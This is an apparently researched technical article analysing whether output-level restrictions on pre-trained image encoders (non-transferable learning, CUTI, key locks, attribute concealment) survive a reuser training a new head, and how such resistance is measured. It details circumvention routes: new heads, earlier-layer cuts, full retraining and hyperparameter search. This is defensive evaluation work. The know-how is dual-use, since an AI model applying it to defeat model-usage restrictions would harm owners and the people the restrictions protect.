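# Whether output-level restrictions can stop reuse of a frozen pre-trained encoder with a new head

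## Encoders, heads and the ways to restrict a model

A pre-trained model is a neural network that one party has trained on a large collection of data and that others then adapt to their own tasks. Pre-trained image classifiers usually have two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called a representation or an embedding. The head, which is much smaller, turns that list into an answer, such as "cat" or "seven". An owner who wants the model to fail on certain data or for certain users can use an output-level restriction, which adds a penalty during training whenever the head gives a good answer in those cases. But someone who reuses the model may replace the head with a newly trained one, and how well the restriction still works then depends on how much it changed the encoder.

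### Training a new head

For an input x, the encoder computes z = f(x), a vector of d numbers, and the head computes its answer from z alone. The simplest head is linear. It computes a score for each class, s = Wz + b, and answers with the highest-scoring class. W holds one weight for every pairing of a class with a number in z, and b holds one constant per class. A linear head can only draw flat boundaries through the space of representations, so it works when the encoder has already placed inputs of different classes in different regions. Larger heads add a layer or two and can draw curved boundaries.

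New-head reuse, which most papers call probing, starts with examples of the new task and their right answers (the labels). The reuser runs each example through the encoder and stores the representation. One pass is enough, because the encoder is frozen: its weights no longer change. The reuser then discards the old head and puts in a new one with as many outputs as the new task has classes, which need not resemble the old classes at all. Training looks for the head weights θ that minimise

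Σᵢ L(h_θ(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where h_θ is the new head, yᵢ is the label of example i and L is a penalty for wrong answers. Only θ moves.

Training a new head on a frozen encoder takes very little computing. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.4 million weights and passes 512 numbers per image to its head. A linear head for ten classes needs 512 × 10 weights and ten constants, 5,130 in all, or roughly one for every two thousand weights in the full network. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to stop harmful uses of encoders, adds that the method needs little data and that a frozen encoder keeps what it learned earlier, whereas retraining a whole network on a new task often overwrites it.

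One encoder can also serve many tasks. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Could Giant Pretrained Image Models Extract Universal Representations?*, froze an image network of 3 billion weights and trained separate heads to find objects, label every pixel of a scene and recognise human actions in video. Although the network had been trained only on still images, with the video head it correctly classified 81.7% of test clips into 400 action categories. The heads were purpose-built networks rather than single linear layers, and Lin and colleagues found that well-placed trainable weights were the key to good results.

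Companies sell access to encoders because they can be reused with new heads. Ding and colleagues note that Clarifai and OpenAI offer interfaces that return representations of a customer's data, on which the customer can train any head. Hospitals have begun to share representations with each other too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes medical centres that share representations of X-rays instead of the images, which saves storage, transmission and computing for everyone downstream.

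Networks have no fixed boundary between encoder and head, and experimenters divide them in different places. Ding and colleagues treat the convolutional layers of their classifiers (the layers that scan an image for local patterns) as the encoder and all the dense layers after them as the head. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey and benchmark of restriction methods, includes attacks that retrain only the last dense layer and freeze everything before it. "New head" results that use different divisions are not directly comparable, because a later division keeps more of the restricted network.

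### Restriction by domain, by key and by attribute

A domain is a body of data with a common origin or look. Digits scanned from envelopes and house numbers photographed in the street are different domains, although both have the same ten classes. To restrict a model by domain, the owner picks an authorised domain, on which the model should work, and a prohibited domain, on which it should fail. (Most papers say "source" and "target".) *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a training method of the same name that many later papers build on. It gives the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it to be useless for teenagers. Sometimes the owner cannot name the prohibited domain in advance and wants the model to fail on everything except the authorised one. For this case, Wang and colleagues generate artificial data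 close to the authorised data and treat it as prohibited.

Ding and colleagues add a category for data that the owner has neither authorised nor prohibited. The model may be used on these "admissible" domains, but the owner does not guarantee its accuracy there. In one of their tests, the authorised domain was a set of general photographs, the prohibited domain was military vehicles, and the admissible domains were ordinary vehicles, animals and weapons.

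Key-based restrictions limit who can use a model rather than which data it works on. For example, a photo-sorting program might work for subscribers who have a secret key but sort at random in a pirated copy without one. Researchers have built this restriction into different parts of the model. In *ActiveGuard* (2021), a control layer returns random answers to unauthorised users. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, authorised users got 99.15% of answers right and unauthorised users 8.92%, about the same as guessing. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) applies the restriction at the input. The model expects images that have been transformed block by block with a secret key, and its accuracy drops sharply on plain images and on images transformed with a wrong key. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) uses the key inside the network to rescale the numbers that pass between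 layers. A classifier of small colour photographs trained this way reached 90.3% accuracy with a correct key. With a wrong key or none, its accuracy was zero because the model chose an extra "reject" output in the head.

A restriction's position in the network affects whether it can prevent reuse of the encoder with a new head. A layer that scrambles final answers, or a reject output, comes after the encoder, so anyone who can cut the network before that point gets representations that the added layer or output does not alter, though training may have changed the earlier layers too.

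Wang and colleagues prefer restricting a model by domain to restricting it by key, because a key controls who may use the model but not what they use it for, so a paying customer can run it on anything. In one version of their method, they stamp a faint patch on the authorised images and train the model to fail on everything without it. The resulting MNIST classifier scored 98.5% on digits with the patch and 11.6% on the same kind of digits without it. This is formally a restriction by domain, but the patch functions as a key, and Wang and colleagues leave to future work whether an outsider could forge it.

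Restriction by attribute permits every input but forbids using it to infer a particular attribute. In the case that He and colleagues study, a hospital releases representations of chest X-rays so that others can train heads to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The same vectors should not reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, which would disclose past invasive treatment. The hospital supplies no head and so has no outputs to degrade, so He and colleagues alter the vectors before release. This restriction also has a difficulty that the other two lack, because chest tubes and collapsed lungs tend to occur together. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a fair guess about the tube, whatever the hospital does to the vectors.

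How the reuser trains the new head depends on the restriction. If the model is restricted by domain, the reuser trains the head on prohibited inputs. If the model requires a key, the reuser trains the head on the ordinary data without the key. If the model is restricted by attribute, the reuser trains the head on permitted inputs labelled with the hidden property.

### Why owners want restrictions

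The older motive for restricting a model is commercial. Wang and colleagues treat a good model as intellectual property that needs protection, and they list what goes into making one: network design, large amounts of good data, long training on professional hardware, and expert tuning. Ding and colleagues put more weight on harm. They suggest that an encoder's owner might want to rule out heads that support discriminatory guesses about people and heads for autonomous weapons.

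These motives call for different standards of success. An owner who only wants to protect an investment succeeds once reusing the encoder is no better than training a new model from scratch. That offers little reassurance to someone worried about weapons if a model trained from scratch would also be good enough for that use, though in that case no restriction on the encoder could have helped.

Many owners rely on terms of use. When Ding and colleagues wrote in 2024, OpenAI prohibited the use of its encoder services for "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity". Such a clause gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't make the vectors any less useful to a customer who breaks it. Ding and colleagues assume that the owner cannot tell, after deployment, whether incoming data belong to the prohibited domain. That is right for an encoder that runs on the customer's own machine,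 but more debatable for an online service, because the provider receives every input and could in principle screen it.

### What the reuser holds

A recipient in the hospital example is in the weakest position, because they get a fixed file of vectors and cannot choose the inputs. A customer of a paid interface can submit any input and receive its representation, but does not know the encoder's structure or weights and cannot change them, so the encoder is necessarily frozen. Ding and colleagues assume this kind of customer. The customer fully controls the head, including its architecture and training, and the owner learns nothing about either.

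A reuser who has the full weights, because the owner published them or somebody leaked them, can choose whether to freeze the encoder. If a restriction has spoiled the final representation, the reuser can also train a head on the output of an earlier layer, where the damage may be smaller. Yan tried this on a small MNIST classifier with a key restriction, assuming that the attacker had the weights but not the key. The new linear head used the output of the first convolutional layer, which represents each image as 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 numbers. With 50 labelled digits, this head reached 58.8%, while a network trained from scratch on the same labels reached 64.8%. Keeping the whole frozen network and replacing only its head gave 97.9%, but that head was not entirely new because Yan initialised it with the old head's weights, minus the reject output.

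Yan takes the poor result of the early cut as a sign that the key had contaminated the first layer's output. But one layer may also compute too little to be useful with 50 labels. The experiment doesn't rule out either explanation, because it compares the early cut with training from scratch and not with the same cut through an unrestricted network.

Someone reusing an encoder also needs labels, and the number assumed varies between papers. Ding and colleagues suggest about 10% of the data from the prohibited domain, and Hong and colleagues gave their attackers 10% of the training set. A tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images would be 6,000 labelled digits, 120 times Yan's smallest label set. In the hospital case, the attacker might be a participating clinic that knows from its own records which of its patients had tubes and uses those labels to train a head for other clinics' patients.

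Hong and colleagues call access to labelled prohibited data a strong assumption and consider an attacker with unlabelled data more realistic. How strong the assumption is depends on the task, since labelling X-rays takes a radiologist but anyone can sort a few hundred photographs into tanks and lorries.

### Stronger and different attacks

A restriction that survives a new head may still fail against an attacker who has the weights and retrains all of them, including the encoder. Full retraining is usually the more effective attack. Hong and colleagues tested it on CIFAR and STL, two sets of small photographs with shared classes. A network restricted with SOPHON, a method designed to resist retraining, scored 24.8% on the prohibited photographs before any attack and 24.5% after attackers continued training only its last layer. When they retrained every weight on the same labelled data, it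 scored 72.9%. Full retraining did not always work: a network restricted with another method, CUTI-domain, stayed below 16% in every such attack. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) treats full retraining as the main threat and criticises earlier work for testing restricted models mostly without any retraining.

The gap between frozen use and full retraining also exists in unrestricted models. One encoder that Lin and colleagues tested, trained to fill in masked parts of images, reached 14.2% on the video-action task when frozen and 75.9% when they retrained the whole network. So a new head's failure on a frozen encoder shows only that the head could not access the ability through the representation. The weights may still be useful for the task.

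In a different attack, a customer copies the encoder by sending many inputs to its interface and training their own network to reproduce the vectors it returns. Ding and colleagues exclude this attack from their study. A faithful copy would inherit any changes the owner had made to the representations, but the customer would have the copy's weights and could retrain them.

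## What a restriction on outputs does and does not constrain

Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a model to minimize a loss that falls when the head does badly on prohibited data. An owner cannot infer from a low loss that the encoder no longer holds the information a new head would need. A model with only two numbers per representation is enough to show why.

### The NTL and CUTI losses

Wang and colleagues train the whole network to minimise

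L = L_auth − min(β, α · L_proh · D), with D = min(β′, α′ · MMD).

L_auth and L_proh are the head's average errors on authorised and prohibited data. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A label puts all its probability on the right class, so the divergence reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the head gives to that class. The error is 2.3 for an even guess among ten classes, close to zero for a confident correct prediction, and has no upper limit for a confident wrong one.

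D grows as the encoder places the two domains further apart. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within each domain with similarities across them:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(p, p′)] − 2 E[k(a, p)].

Here a and a′ are representations of authorised inputs, p and p′ are representations of prohibited inputs, and E is an average over random pairs. The similarity k(z, z′) = e^(−‖z − z′‖²) is 1 for identical vectors and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The formula does not use class labels, and MMD is zero if the representations of the two domains have the same distribution.

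The loss multiplies the prohibited error by the distance D, so bad answers on prohibited data do not lower the loss if the encoder puts both domains in the same place. The loss subtracts this penalty, and the prohibited error can grow without limit, so Wang and colleagues set the caps β and β′ to keep the error and the distance from dominating the loss and disturbing convergence. They used α = α′ = 0.1 and β = β′ = 1. With D at 1, the penalty reaches its cap when the average prohibited error is 10, which corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Beyond that, worse answers no longer lower the loss, and only the authorised data still change the weights.

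A different group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Barrier*, proposed a simpler penalty with no distance and no caps. Their method takes its name, CUTI, from an artificial "compact un-transferable isolation domain". The loss alternates between two forms from one pass through the data to the next:

L = L_auth − L_proh and L = L_auth − L_CUTI.

L_CUTI is the error on the artificial domain. To build that domain, the method passes prohibited images through the network and, after each of its five blocks, rescales and shifts their internal values using the mean and spread of authorised images at the same point. The group treats these statistics as an image's style, such as its texture, brightness and background. The artificial data combine prohibited content with something close to authorised style, and the model is trained to fail on them as well. Although this mixing happens inside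 the network, the penalty still depends only on the head's outputs.

Most later methods also act on outputs. In the survey by Hong and colleagues, ten methods have a term meant to degrade performance on the prohibited domain, and seven of them, including CUTI, apply that term to outputs alone. Instead of maximising error, some methods train towards a reachable target, such as a wrong label or equal probability for every class.

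NTL and CUTI both work when tested with their own heads. On the CIFAR and STL photographs, Hong and colleagues measured 65.7% accuracy on the prohibited domain for an ordinary model, 9.9% for NTL and 10.7% for CUTI. Guessing among the ten classes gives about 10%. Accuracy on the authorised domain fell from 88.2% to 83.9% with NTL and 85.1% with CUTI.

### A bad head on an unchanged encoder

L_proh depends only on the answers the encoder and head produce together. For many encoders, there is a head that answers well on authorised inputs and badly on prohibited ones. When such a head exists, training can reach a low loss by changing the head alone. A low loss therefore does not show that the encoder changed, or that its representations have stopped separating the prohibited classes.

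Suppose an encoder gives two numbers for each input, and there are two classes, "+" and "−", equally common in both domains. The first number is 0 for authorised inputs and 1 for prohibited ones, and the second number gives the class. The owner's head adds 5 times the first number to the second and outputs "+" when the result is positive. A reuser's new head uses only the second number.

| Input | Representation | Owner's score | Owner's answer | New head's answer |
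|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised, class + | (0, +1) | +1 | + | + |
| Authorised, class − | (0, −1) | −1 | − | − |
| Prohibited, class + | (1, +1) | +6 | + | + |
| Prohibited, class − | (1, −1) | +4 | + (wrong) | − |

The owner's head is right on every authorised input and on half of the prohibited ones. If its score s is converted to a probability for "+" using 1/(1 + e^(−s)), its log loss is 0.002 on the prohibited "+" input and 4.018 on the prohibited "−" input, a mean of 2.01. If the head had ignored the first number, the mean loss would have been 0.31 in both domains. The extra term therefore multiplies the prohibited loss by more than six, but leaves the authorised loss at 0.31 and the encoder unchanged. The new head scores 100% on the prohibited inputs, and one labelled example of each class is enough to find it.

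The owner can make the outputs look even worse by raising the head's weight on the first number. Raising it from 5 to 21 brings the mean prohibited error to 10, where an NTL penalty without the distance factor would reach its cap. The CUTI loss has no cap, so it keeps falling as the weight grows. None of this changes how hard the reuser's task is.

Put more generally, the reuser looks for the head with the lowest prohibited error on the frozen encoder. The owner's head is one of the heads that the reuser could have chosen, so

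lowest error of any head ≤ error of the owner's head.

An owner who wants to prevent reuse needs a lower bound on the left-hand side, but measuring the model's own outputs gives only an upper bound.

A restriction on outputs does constrain the encoder in one respect. If the encoder gave prohibited inputs the same representations as authorised inputs of the same class, every head would be equally accurate on both domains. A large gap in accuracy therefore shows that the encoder represents at least some prohibited inputs differently. In the example, the difference is in the first number. Ordinary encoders often separate the domains too when their inputs look dissimilar, and a head can use that separation even though no restriction created it.

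### Information in the answers and in the representation

Information theory leads to the same conclusion. The mutual information I(a; b) between two quantities is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. In a classifier, the class y partly determines the input x, and the representation z and the head's answer ŷ follow in turn:

y → x → z → ŷ.

For any such chain, the data-processing inequality states that

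I(ŷ; y) ≤ I(z; y).

A head can discard information about the class but cannot create any. If the representation holds little information about the prohibited classes, every head must therefore do badly on them. But an owner who knows only that a head's answers hold little information can't conclude that the representation does too. In the two-number example, the owner's head answers "+" to every prohibited input, so its answers carry 0 bits about the class, while the second number in the representation carries the full 1 bit.

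Wang and colleagues reach the opposite result. They motivate their loss with a theorem that I(z; y) falls when the prohibited error rises. Their proof assumes the chain z → ŷ → y, in which the representation is related to the class only through the head's answer, so I(z; y) ≤ I(ŷ; y). But an earlier proof in the same appendix uses the order y → x → z, where x is the input. When the head computes ŷ from z, this order gives I(ŷ; y) ≤ I(z; y) instead. Both orders can hold only if the head's answer contains everything the representation reveals about the class. An owner would need to establish this, and it is false in the two-number example.

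The theorem has another gap, because answers with high error can still be informative. For example, a head could answer every digit with the next one, giving "4" for a 3 and "0" for a 9. Its accuracy would be zero and its error could be arbitrarily large. But anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse it and recover every digit, so the answers would still carry all 3.3 bits of information about which of ten equally common digits was shown. DSO, a method in the survey by Hong and colleagues, uses shifted labels of this kind as its training target.

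The data-processing argument is also limited because information in a representation may be hard to extract. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026), a study of when encoders serve new tasks, gives an example with four equally likely inputs, each described by two bits. The task is to say whether the bits differ. One encoder outputs only the answer, and another outputs both bits. A linear head on the first encoder makes no mistakes. The second encoder holds more information, but the best linear head on it gets one input in four wrong because no straight line separates inputs whose bits differ from those whose bits match.

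They also showed the effect with trained networks by applying reversible transformations, which lose no information, to a frozen encoder's representations. When all inputs shared one transformation, the accuracy of new heads stayed at 41%. When the transformation varied from input to input, accuracy fell to 1.5%, and it returned to 41% once they undid the transformations. So an encoder can retain a prohibited ability in a form that a particular reuser fails to extract. The owner's outputs don't reveal whether this has happened either.

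### Does joint training change the encoder anyway?

The two-number example keeps the encoder fixed and changes only the head. Real training changes both at once, so one may object that the encoder will lose information about the prohibited classes during training.

The example shows how that could happen. To raise the error on the prohibited "−" input, training pushes its representation in the direction (5, 1), because these are the head's weights on the two numbers. Most of the push changes the first number, which only widens the gap between domains. The smaller change to the second number moves the "−" input towards "+", which tends to merge the prohibited classes. The prohibited "+" input hardly moves, since the head is already confident about it and the push there is about 400 times weaker. With enough training, the two representations could meet, but they could also pass each other,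 and a new head could then separate them again with the signs reversed.

How much the output penalty merges the prohibited classes in the encoder depends on the head's weights, when the penalty reaches its cap, and whether the encoder can change its representations of prohibited inputs without disturbing those of authorised ones. A larger head weight on the first number in the encoder's output turns the penalty's push further away from the direction that would merge the classes. Two networks can end training with the same loss even if only one of them has merged its prohibited classes.

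The strongest evidence for the objection comes from Hong and colleagues, who replaced the last layer of NTL and CUTI models and trained the new layer on prohibited photographs. Accuracy stayed near 10%, so something before the last layer must have made the prohibited classes hard to distinguish. That need not have been the encoder, because the head in the original NTL networks has three dense layers, and replacing only the last leaves the other two in place.

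A small addition to the example shows why this matters. Suppose the owner's head first computes two intermediate values,

u = max(0, second − 5 × first) and v = max(0, −second − 5 × first),

and then answers "+" if u is larger than v. Authorised inputs give (u, v) = (1, 0) or (0, 1), which the last layer can easily tell apart. Both prohibited inputs give (0, 0). A new last layer that receives only u and v can't do better than 50%, while a new head attached to the encoder's own two numbers still scores 100%. Failure at a late cut is therefore compatible with an encoder that never changed.

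### NTL's distance term

NTL's loss also contains D, which depends directly on the representations, so NTL is not purely a restriction on outputs. Wang and colleagues added D because they were concerned that a loss based only on errors might make the classifier more sensitive to the domain and have "little effect" on the encoder. They note that someone with a few labelled prohibited examples could then easily restore the lost accuracy by adapting the classifier.

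D does influence the encoder. Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell the two domains apart from their representations, and used it to estimate how much information the encoder gives about the domain. On MNIST the estimate rose throughout NTL training. But a new head needs information about an input's class, not its domain. Ding and colleagues criticize NTL on this point, arguing that the distance between domains cannot ensure the restriction because the prohibited classes may remain far apart from each other.

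In the two-number encoder, the domains are already separate, with an MMD of 0.64, so D is 0.064 and the penalty is not zero. With a weight of about 312 on the first number, the head alone can bring even the full NTL penalty to its cap, while the second number still gives the class perfectly. Such a weight would be extreme in practice, and training would probably also move the domains apart. Moving the prohibited inputs further out along the first number raises D without affecting the second number.

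The experiments on NTL's settings do not isolate the effect of the distance term. Wang and colleagues varied α′, the factor on MMD, from 0.01 to 0.50, and the accuracy of an MNIST classifier on prohibited USPS digits stayed between 14.2% and 14.5%. But α and α′ multiply each other in the loss, so unless D reaches its own cap, changing α′ scales the whole penalty without altering the balance between error and distance. CUTI reduces its own head's accuracy to chance without a distance term, so a low score from such a head is poor evidence that a distance term had an effect.

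Ding and colleagues point out that both methods were designed to stop a different attacker, who runs the trained model directly on prohibited data without retraining any of it. Only the head's outputs matter against that attacker, so a restriction that exists only in the head is enough.

### Encoders with equal accuracy but different reuse

Meng and colleagues used unrestricted networks to test whether a model's success on its original task determines how useful its encoder is for new ones. They trained 15 models to judge relations between pairs of images from Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple solid shapes. Five models learned only this task. Another five also had to make a three-valued label (match, mismatch or unknown) recoverable from the representation, and the last five did the same with the names of the three values exchanged. All 15 reached 100% accuracy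 on the original validation data.

The experimenters then trained new heads for new tasks on the frozen encoders, in 1,004 evaluations that they had selected without looking at how the encoders performed. They averaged the results over budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labelled examples for each value of the three-valued label. The encoders trained on the original task alone averaged 64.1%, and the other two groups averaged 60.4% and 60.3%. The first group scored higher than both other groups in all five sets of matched training runs. With all the available labels, the gaps shrank to 0.28 and 0.40 percentage points.

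Encoders whose heads had perfect accuracy still differed in how reusable they were, though the differences were modest and nearly vanished when the reuser had plenty of labels. The experiment supports the general point that a head's accuracy does not fully determine the encoder. It does not measure how a restricted encoder behaves, because none of these models had a penalty for good answers.

Differences were larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In nine pairs of encoders, accuracy on the original task differed by an average of 0.36 points. With few labels, the encoders trained with the additional label did 17.2 points better on new tasks, whereas on Shapes3D they did worse. Meng and colleagues attribute such reversals to the choice of new tasks, since the extra training helps with tasks that depend on the additional label but need not help with others. An encoder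 that is hard to reuse for one task its owner prohibits may therefore still be useful for another.

The number of labels also mattered for tasks that did depend on the additional label. In a separate comparison on such tasks, the extra training added 17.2 points with few labels and 2.4 points with all of them (95% confidence interval for the smaller gain: −2.6 to 9.9). One encoder may therefore look much less useful than another to someone with a handful of examples, yet be almost as useful to someone with thousands.

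## How resistance to a new head is measured

To test a restricted encoder, a tester acts as a reuser would, freezing the encoder and training a new head on labelled prohibited data. The new-head accuracy is the share of unseen prohibited examples that the head gets right. It depends on both the encoder and the head, so the same encoder can look well protected in one test and poorly protected in another.

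### Choices that change the result

A tester has to make at least six choices, any of which can change the result:

- Where to read the representation: at the encoder's output, at an earlier layer or inside the owner's old head.
- What kind of head to train, how large, and from which starting weights. Ding and colleagues tried heads of one to four dense layers, with between 250,000 and 136 million weights. The attacks in the benchmark by Hong and colleagues start the last layer either from random weights or from the weights the owner left in it.
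- How to train it. *Non-transferable Pruning* includes a classifier of MNIST digits that CUTI had restricted against USPS digits. The experimenters froze the early layers and retrained the final linear layers on 10% of the USPS data. Accuracy was 18% with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001, 73% with 0.0001 and 7% with 0.00001. The stopping rule matters for the same reason, since a head with a small learning rate may need far more steps.
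- How many labels to use. Ding and colleagues start from 10% of the training data and go up to all of it, which weakened their restriction slightly.
- How many runs to make. Each run has a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. *Non-transferable Pruning* repeats each experiment with five seeds.
- Whether to adapt to the defence. A tester who knows which heads the owner trained against can look for one that the owner left out.

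Papers usually report an average over runs, but a reuser can try several settings, check each on a few spare labelled examples and keep the best. Across the three learning rates in the CUTI example, the average is 33% and the best is 73%. The best result is more relevant to an owner worried about misuse.

A low score can also mean that the tester trained the head badly. The most direct check is to run the same procedure on the unrestricted encoder. Ding and colleagues also trained each of their head designs on the authorised digits, and all scored above 99%. The designs can therefore learn from this encoder, but settings that suit the authorised data may not suit the prohibited data.

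### Accuracy drops and the Protection Performance Index

Ding and colleagues report the relative accuracy drop,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

where both accuracies come from new heads, the first on the original encoder and the second on the restricted one. The owner wants a large drop on the prohibited domain and a small one on the authorised domain. To put both into one number, they define the Protection Performance Index (PPI):

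PPI = (prohibited before / prohibited after) / (authorised before / authorised after).

Suppose a restriction cuts new-head accuracy from 88% to 16% on the prohibited domain and from 99% to 90% on the authorised one. The relative drops are 81.8% and 9.1%. The ratios of original to restricted accuracy are 5.5 and 1.1, and dividing the first by the second gives a PPI of 5. An encoder that the restriction did not affect would have a PPI of 1.

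The index is unreliable when heads fail completely. Suppose that 16% of the prohibited test images show a 0 and 8% show a 6. A head that always predicts "0" scores 16%, for a PPI of 5, while one that always predicts "6" scores 8%, for a PPI of 10. Neither head uses the representation, but the encoder appears twice as well protected with the second. Published results may include such cases. Ding and colleagues trained sixteen heads on one encoder restricted with their method, EncoderLock. The heads had only four different accuracies on USPS digits, between 8.47% and 17.89%, and twelve of them tied at 17.89%. Heads that each predict a single class would produce ties like these.

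Reporting the majority-class share next to the accuracy would show whether the head does better than always predicting the most common class. A tester could also average the per-class accuracies, which gives exactly 10% on a ten-class task for any head that always predicts the same class.

PPI values are also hard to compare across tasks, because the maximum PPI depends on how well the original encoder performed on each task. In tests by Ding and colleagues, an unrestricted MNIST encoder supported 96.35% accuracy on USPS but only 43.74% on photographed house numbers. If a restriction lowered both to 10% without reducing MNIST accuracy, the PPI would be 9.6 for USPS and 4.4 for house numbers.

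Dividing one ratio by the other also hides how much accuracy the owner loses on the authorised domain. A restriction that cuts prohibited accuracy from 90% to 30% and leaves authorised accuracy unchanged has a PPI of 3. A restriction that cuts prohibited accuracy from 90% to 10% and authorised accuracy from 90% to 30% also has a PPI of 3, but it would ruin the product. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two accuracies separately.

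### Comparison with training from scratch

Neither measure accounts for what the reuser could do without the encoder. Ding and colleagues therefore propose a security criterion with two conditions. A new head's accuracy on the prohibited domain must not exceed that of a model trained from scratch, and the loss on the authorised domain must stay within a set limit, 2% in their example. They argue that an attacker has no incentive to use an encoder that meets the first condition. EncoderLock met both conditions on three pairs of digit datasets, and the unrestricted encoder did not.

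This is a better standard than a raw accuracy drop because it measures the advantage the encoder gives, but only in accuracy. Training a new head takes much less computation than training a whole network, so a reuser may still gain from an encoder that only matches the baseline's accuracy. The difference in computation grows with the size of the model. One image encoder that Ding and colleagues tested had taken about 2.6 days to train on 16 graphics processors.

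The criterion also compares a new head on the encoder only with a baseline trained on the labels without the encoder. A reuser can combine the two approaches by training a network that receives both the image and the encoder's representation of it. If the encoder separates a few classes that the baseline confuses, this network can beat the baseline even when a new head on the encoder does worse.

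The result depends on the baseline. A poorly tuned model trained from scratch makes the encoder look more useful than it is, and a reuser with access to another public encoder has a better alternative than training from scratch. The result also depends on where the network is cut to attach the new head. Of the two heads that Yan attached to one key-restricted network, one beat the baseline and the other fell below it.

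### Measuring the gain over many sample sizes

Pre-trained models tend to help most when labels are scarce, and with enough labels a model trained from scratch often catches up. A comparison between the two at one number of labels is therefore weak evidence about how they compare at other numbers. *Non-transferable Pruning* proposes the area under the sample-wise learning curve (SLC-AUC), which covers a range of sample sizes.

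The tester trains on progressively larger portions of the prohibited data and plots test accuracy against the number of examples, on a logarithmic scale. One curve starts from the pre-trained model and the other from random weights. SLC-AUC is the signed area between them:

SLC-AUC = ∫ [A_pre(n) − A_scratch(n)] d(log n).

The area is positive if the pre-trained model helps on the whole and negative if the reuser would do better without it. Suppose the pre-trained model leads by 20 percentage points at 10 and at 100 examples, by 5 points at 1,000, and has no lead at 10,000. With base-10 logarithms, each tenfold increase counts as one unit, so joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.20 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.35. With natural logarithms, the area would be 0.81. The definition doesn't specify the base or the range of sample sizes, so values from different papers are comparable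 only if both match.

On 20 pairs of digit sets, the areas ranged from 0.16 to 1.64 for NTL and from 0.68 to 2.12 for CUTI. These positive areas mean that both methods left models easier to adapt than random weights. The paper's own method, which deletes selected weights, had a negative area in 16 of the 20 pairs. These figures come from retraining the whole network, so they do not measure reuse of a frozen encoder. A tester could adapt the measure by drawing the first curve from new heads on the frozen encoder and keeping the same scratch curve.

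That version would need a third curve, for new heads on the unrestricted encoder. Even without a restriction, the area could be negative when labels are plentiful, because a model trained from scratch can adjust every weight and a frozen encoder can't. Pre-training on dissimilar data has a similar effect. Before adding any restriction, the experimenters found that a network trained on synthetic digits gave a large advantage on MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds), whereas one trained on STL photographs gave no apparent advantage.

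Positive and negative parts of the area can also cancel. A model that leads by 20 points at 10 examples, ties at 100 and trails by 20 at 1,000 has an area of zero, even though someone reusing it with 10 labeled examples gains 20 points. The full curves are more informative than the area because they show this gain.

### What a family of heads can extract

All of these measures describe particular heads. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition for a whole family of them, such as all linear heads or all heads with one hidden layer. Call the family V. For a representation z and a class y, the usable information, or V-information, is

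I_V(z → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | z).

H_V(y | z) is the lowest average log loss that any head in V can reach when given the representation, and H_V(y) is the lowest that any can reach without it. With ten equally common classes, a head without the representation does best by assigning equal probabilities, which gives a loss of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If the best linear head reduces the loss to 2.32 bits, the representation contains 1 bit of information about the class that linear heads can use.

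If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information, but for smaller families it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much mutual information about its subject as the plain text does but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption increases the usable information, even though the data-processing inequality means it cannot increase the mutual information. Similarly, adding a layer to a reuser's head can let it detect classes that a linear head misses.

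An owner who has hidden a class from one family of heads may not have hidden it from another. Xu and colleagues tested this on representations trained to conceal a sensitive attribute of the people in three tabular datasets. Each representation had been trained against one type of neural network, and the experimenters then attacked it with other types. The concealment held up well against the type used in training but failed against the others. Although the data were not images, the training resembles that of a restriction developed against a single design of head.

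Low usable information does not limit accuracy either. In the two-bit example from Meng and colleagues, the encoder outputs two bits and the task is to say whether they differ. The best linear head, judged by log loss, assigns equal probability to both answers on all four inputs. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as for a head that receives no input, so usable information for linear heads is zero. But another linear head can classify three of the four inputs correctly. Its log loss is above 1 bit because its loss on the fourth input rises by more than its loss on the others falls, but a reuser who only wants correct answers would prefer it.

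### Control tasks

Researchers who train heads to study what a model has learned worry about the opposite mistake of crediting the representation for something the head did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses nothing about its input, a sufficiently expressive head with enough data can learn any task from it. They propose training the same head on a control task with random labels. In their experiments, the real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a head could learn the task only by memorising words. The head's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

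They trained heads on representations from ELMo, a language model that gives a vector for each word in a sentence:

| Head | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three heads perform equally well on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly as well as it can tag, so its high score is weaker evidence that the representation organises words by part of speech.

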